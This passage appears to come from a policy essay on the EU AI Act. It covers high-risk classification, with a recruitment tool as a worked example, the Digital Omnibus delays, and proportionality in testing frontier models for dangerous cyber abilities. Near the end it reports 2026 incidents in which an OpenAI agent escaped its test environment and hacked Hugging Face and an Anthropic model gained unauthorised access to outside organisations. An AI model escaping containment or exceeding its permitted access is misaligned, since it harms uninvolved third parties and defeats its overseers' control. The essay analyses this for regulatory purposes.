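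A deployer can complete this list without answering whether a less intrusive method would do, which is the question at the necessity step, or showing that the benefit outweighs the harm. The authority does not have to approve the assessment. The GDPR fills part of the gap because its own impact assessment, required for high-risk uses of personal data, must cover necessity and proportionality. Since the Digital Omnibus, a deployer may refer to that assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work without reducing protection, provided the GDPR assessment was good. The European Parliament and Council also told the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for deployers, perhaps as an automated tool. Canada's experience suggests that someone outside the deployer should read the answers.

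### A recruitment tool, step by step

Suppose a retailer receives 3,000 applications for 40 jobs. Reading each for five minutes would take 250 hours. The retailer wants to buy software that scores the applications so that its recruiters read only the best 300, which would take 25 hours. The classification works as follows:

1. The software is an AI system, because it learned from earlier hiring decisions which applicants to prefer. A filter that removes everyone without a driving licence, following a rule that staff wrote, probably would not be.
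2. The provider intends it for ranking applicants. It has to settle the class before it sells the software, so it cannot wait to see what customers do with it.
3. The use is not prohibited. If the provider added a function that detects nervousness in video interviews, this would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.
4. Annex III covers systems for recruiting and selecting people, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.
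5. The exemption in Article 6(3) is not available, because scoring people on their skills and careers is profiling. It does not help that a recruiter makes the final choice.
6. The software is therefore high-risk. The provider must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The retailer must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is using the software.
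7. The retailer does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company and recruitment is not one of the private uses in Article 27. A city that used the same software to hire clerks would need one.

The Act's classification does not consider the 225 hours saved, just as Canada's score gives little weight to efficiency. The seventh step is hard to justify from the applicant's point of view, since the software can treat her just as unfairly in either place.

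Software that only converted CVs into a standard format, without scoring anyone, would perform a narrow procedural task and could be exempt. But a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting CV-ranking software into a converter and a separate scoring module, because the European Commission assesses such components together if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

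### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties in this example do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has weakened |
| Since 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
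| Since 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties and the right to complain |
| Since 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
| From 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare |
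| From 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

If the retailer's software rejects an applicant today, she can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and on discrimination law. But she cannot yet insist on the data quality, human oversight or notice that the AI Act's high-risk rules will require.

The rules were delayed mainly because companies did not know how to comply. Technical standards are supposed to turn requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy into something a provider can test, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Future of Privacy Forum's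 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that several member states had not yet appointed supervisory authorities. The European Parliament and Council concluded that the benefits of enforcing the rules on time did not justify the added costs.

The delay applies proportionality to the burden on companies. This reasoning is convincing for the technical requirements, because a provider that guessed what the standards would say might have had to build its testing twice. It is less convincing for simple duties that need no standard. A retailer can tell applicants that software ranks them without waiting for a technical standard, yet this duty moved to December 2027 with the others.

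The delay is longer for systems already on the market when it ends. If a provider puts its recruitment software on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the provider significantly changes the design. This exemption also covers further copies of the same version. Most software changes often enough that the exemption will end at some point, but the rule gives providers an incentive to sell early and then change little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

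### Other changes and objections to the Omnibus

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus made several duties lighter. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified this mainly by the burden on smaller firms. The change could weaken oversight, because a recruiter who does not know how an AI ranking can go wrong is less likely to notice when it does. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign competent people to oversee them.

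Another change may help affected people by letting providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of systems. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They may not give anyone else access, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. These conditions amount to a small proportionality test. The change could help deployers that lack the data to measure bias, as South Wales Police did.

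The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presented the Omnibus as a way to support companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The data protection authorities supported simplification in principle but warned that delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was developing quickly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real because they mainly bought time. Her point is fair insofar as a company that found the requirements excessive in 2026 will face nearly the same ones in 2027. But if the main problem was the missing standards, companies needed the extra time.

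### Fixed categories or a test in each case

The most basic criticism of the Act, which predates the Omnibus, is that it does not adequately treat fundamental rights as rights. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and colleagues, made this criticism of the European Commission's first draft. It argued that anyone who interferes with a right should have to pass a demanding test of necessity and proportionality. Under the draft, a provider only had to identify its system's category and meet the technical requirements, many of which it could check itself. A welfare agency could then buy well-documented, accurate software without anyone asking whether it needed to profile claimants at all.

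They also criticised the draft for giving the people affected no right to complain to the supervisory authority and no other individual rights. The draft therefore treated them largely as people for providers and regulators to protect.

The final Act addressed part of this by adding the fundamental rights impact assessment and rights to complain and to receive an explanation. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the supervisory authority. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation if a deployer used the output of an Annex III system for a decision that significantly affects her and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the software did not decide alone,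 so the rejected applicant could use it if a recruiter made the final decision.

These rights are fairly weak, and the Act supports self-determination more by informing people than by giving them control. The authority must consider complaints in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle a complainant to a decision on her case. The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not include a review of the decision, and the Act contains no general right to object to the software or have a person decide again. Article 86 also does not cover exempt systems, and it probably has little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

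Defenders of fixed categories reply that they are predictable and cheaper. If a provider sold its recruitment software to 500 employers and each needed 40 hours to work out the risk level, they would spend 20,000 hours in total and probably reach different results. With a list, the provider classifies the software once. The European Commission also points out that the classification has the same effect in every member state and spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. Affected people benefit too, because a job applicant can point to the list without having to prove that the software is dangerous.

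In practice, the categories are less predictable than this suggests. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining them. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that it released a draft on 19 May. The part on Annex III alone runs to about 147 pages. Using the categories is still easier than weighing every system from scratch, but it is harder than looking up a product on a list.

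The two methods also suit different questions. A list works well for deciding who has to test software, keep records and submit to supervision, because these duties make sense for nearly every system that ranks applicants or claimants. Whether a particular authority may use a system on particular people depends on the alternatives and on what the system achieves there, so a list is a poor way to decide it. This second question remains open under the Act, because data protection law and fundamental rights still apply and classing a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. Smuha and colleagues were right that the Act rarely raises the question. A busy authority may take a completed compliance file as the answer, but a court need not. A successor to SyRI could meet every requirement for high-risk systems and still violate the right to private life if linking two registers would have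 found the same fraud.

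## Testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities

The AI Act's risk levels depend on what an application is for, but the same general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can summarise a lease or help someone attack a hospital's computers. The Act therefore requires the providers of the most advanced models to find out what their models can do. Here proportionality protects the providers, because the regulator has to justify the testing it demands.

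### The duty and the code

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers from the most advanced capabilities, such as cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to evaluate it and reduce the risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

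A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way for providers to meet their duties. The relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a full risk assessment, at minimum before a model goes on the market. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds protections and repeats the process. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when a wider group of users gets access.

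Under the principle of proportionality in the code's recitals, the degree of scrutiny should match the risk, and a provider need not repeat an assessment that is still adequate. The provider will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. The code's first draft named suitability and necessity as tests of proportionality, according to Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*.

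The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years. If that happens and the European Commission doesn't adjust the threshold, the heaviest duties will also apply to models that are no longer among the most capable.

### When a test is suitable

Neither the Act nor the code settles how much testing a regulator may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes a method for deciding this. It grew out of workshops held by the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. Half of the 22 authors work for the Commission, though they write in a personal capacity, so regulators helped to work out the limits on what they may demand.

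A test is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about a particular risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this by four criteria:

- **Realistic.** The test reflects real conditions, including incomplete information and human behaviour.
- **Sensitive.** It registers meaningful differences in ability. If every model scores 98%, or every model scores zero, the test reveals little.
- **Specific.** It measures abilities that matter for the harm in question. A good result in a general programming exam, for instance, is only loose evidence about cyberattacks.
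- **Rigorous.** It follows the science of measurement, so that it measures what it is meant to measure and gives similar results when someone repeats it.

All four are matters of degree, and how far a test must meet each one depends on the case.

### The frontier of burden and information

At the necessity step, the regulator compares tests. The burden of a test consists of intrusion, for example if testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupt the service, and the computing power, time and staff needed to develop and run it. A test is necessary for obtaining a given level of information if no less burdensome test provides at least that much.

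Suppose a regulator tries three tests on 100 models whose abilities it already knows, and counts how often each test reaches the right verdict.

| Test | Staff time for all 100 models | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Short quiz | 20 hours | 70 |
| Automated practical tasks | 200 hours | 90 |
| Trial led by outside experts | 500 hours | 85 |

If 60 right verdicts are the minimum, all three tests are suitable. The expert trial is unnecessary, because the practical tasks do better in less than half the time. The quiz and the practical tasks both pass. On a chart of information against burden, they lie on what Mougan and colleagues call the frontier, the line on which nobody can gain information without adding burden. In practice, each kind of test is a curve rather than a single point, because testers can use more tasks or give the model better tools, which adds burden and may reveal more.

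The necessity step therefore rules out only wasteful tests. It doesn't establish how much the regulator needs to know, so most of the decision is made at the balancing step, as it was with fraud detection.

Balancing selects a point on the frontier. Replacing the quiz with the practical tasks takes 180 more hours and yields 20 more right verdicts, or 9 hours per extra right verdict. If the experts improved their trial so that it reached 95 right verdicts, it would join the frontier, but each of its 5 extra right verdicts would take 60 hours. That is a small burden if a wrong verdict could lead to the release of a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals, but a large one if the worst likely result is more spam. Under EU law, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit, and courts leave regulators some discretion where the assessment is complex.

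Mougan and colleagues would also consider the provider's size, its plans for releasing the model and whether the provider caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that announces a launch in two weeks would have little reason to complain that a test takes three weeks. Size is a more doubtful factor, because a dangerous model can do as much harm if it comes from a small company as from a large one. It would be better to help the small company with the testing than to accept less certainty about its model.

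### Three cybersecurity tests

The article works through a scenario in which a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing tests:

- HonestCyberEval costs little to set up and run. It makes the task easier than it would be in practice, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and its wider range of tasks distinguishes better between stronger and weaker models. It takes considerably more effort to set up and more computing power to run.
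- CyberGym appears to be the most expensive. It covers the largest and most varied set of cases, which makes its results more realistic and statistically firmer.

Each of the three tests forms part of the frontier, because some versions of it provide a level of information that neither of the other two can match with less burden. Mougan and colleagues do not choose between the tests, because the choice would depend on the model and on all the other evidence about it. They also give no figures for burden in hours or euros and no scores for information. Their frontier is a way of arranging an argument, and a company that wanted to prove a regulator's demand excessive would still have to supply the measurements.

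### Starting with the cheap test

Testers should therefore begin with unintrusive tests that require few resources, such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails a simplified task, it is unlikely to succeed at the real one, and testers can stop. If the result is unclear, or the model scores near the maximum or shows signs of higher risk, they should move on to more realistic tasks, with longer running times or access to tools. They should continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

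In the invented example above, the quiz takes 12 minutes per model and the practical tasks take two hours. If a provider gives the quiz to ten versions of a model and the practical tasks only to the three with worrying results, testing takes 8 hours, compared with 20 if all ten do the practical tasks.

A failed test is a good reason to stop assessing a model early only if the testers tried hard. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. A provider that wants to stop early benefits from a half-hearted attempt, much as a Canadian department can benefit from not knowing the answer to a risk question. Someone outside the company should therefore check the failures as well as the successes.

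Cheap tests may also be of little use for the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the latest models have acquired dangerous abilities in cyberattacks. If they are right, a quick cybersecurity test can no longer rule out such abilities in these models, and most of the savings will go to providers of weaker ones.

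### Proportionality and precaution

The precautionary principle allows EU authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has established how likely it is. It seems to conflict with proportionality, because authorities will struggle to show that a measure is worth the burden if they cannot say how large the danger is.

Mougan and colleagues reconcile the two at the balancing step. As long as the risk estimate is too uncertain, that uncertainty weighs heavily in favour of more testing. Proportionality still determines which test comes next and allows testing to end once confidence is adequate.

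This solution reverses the role of uncertainty in Alexy's weight formula, where weak evidence of a benefit counts against the state. The reversal makes sense because the benefit of a test is information, which is more valuable the less anyone knows. A regulator can reasonably ask a company to find out whether its own model is dangerous, even though a welfare agency should not profile thousands of households on a mere suspicion that profiling might work. The argument is weaker for keeping a model off the market, which burdens the provider far more and produces less information about the risk. The regulator should need some evidence of danger, or a provider's refusal to test, before taking that step.

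The code also applies precaution earlier, when providers identify risks. It calls on them to consider where current trends in adoption and development are leading, as well as what models do today.

### What nobody can measure yet

The method relies on quantities that have no agreed measure. Mougan and colleagues say that researchers still have to determine the minimum amount of information that makes a test suitable. Researchers also need a way to tell when two tests are equally effective. One test may be more realistic while another is more reliable, and a single score like the one in the invented table would hide the difference. Where the evidence is insufficient, someone has to judge whether the difference matters for the risk in question.

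It is also unclear how far providers can reduce the cost and intrusiveness of tests without losing information, and how to weigh one against the other. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers who develop tests to publish how burdensome and effective their tests are compared with others. These comparisons would help regulators discard wasteful tests, but regulators would still need to decide how much confidence is "adequate", which depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

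### People who never chose the model

The burden that this method counts falls almost entirely on the provider. The method also counts disruption to the model's users, but it considers other people only as potential victims of the model. This leaves out the danger that testing itself can pose to outsiders, which became visible in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Realistic tests can create this danger because they give a model tools and time. The regulator should count the danger as part of a test's burden, or accept the test only if the provider can contain the danger.

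The larger question is how much say people have over a model they don't use. Suppose a woman has never used a chatbot, and criminals use a model to attack the hospital where she is waiting for an operation. Consent and the right to object would not help her, because nobody processed her data or made a decision about her. Unlike the women in the Swedish screening trial, she may also get none of the benefit. Even if she could refuse the model for herself, the criminals could still use it.

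Self-determination can therefore only be collective here, as it was for Māori shoppers facing a biased camera. People already decide together, through parliaments, how safe bridges and power stations must be, and the AI Act is a decision of that kind. But the Act leaves much of the judgement about acceptable risk to others. Under the code, each provider writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to release a model. The recitals recognise the importance of engaging expert or lay representatives of civil society, but they don't require providers to follow their views.

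Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, raises a criticism that also applies to the balancing step. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. A provider could then state which point on the frontier it chose, what learning more would have required, and how much uncertainty remained, while keeping the dangerous tasks themselves secret. Disclosure would not give the public control, but they need it to know what risk someone has accepted on their behalf and to argue about that risk in elections and in complaints to the AI Office.

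### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers increase in steps, much like stepwise testing. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require corrective measures. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it requested is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

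An evaluation can be very intrusive. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers may get access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. But the access must be appropriate to the aim, and the Commission must specify in advance what it wants and on what conditions, partly to ensure proportionality. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

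The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The hacking incidents then became its first difficult case. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reports, citing Euronews. The companies had to say in which cases models had broken out of containment, whether this affected the EU, and what they had changed in response, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel contributed questions.

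Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. Constantin reports the view that this exemption includes testing. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less sense once an agent enters the systems of another organisation, which never agreed to take part. A broad exemption would also fit badly with the code, under which providers are expected to assess risks during development.

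The signatories of the open letter want the Office to escalate where needed, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that providers declare. This work requires staff. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. If 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, the evaluations unit has fewer than three people for each. The Office's capacity also affects proportionality, because a long test report burdens the provider without protecting anyone if nobody at the Office has time to check it.
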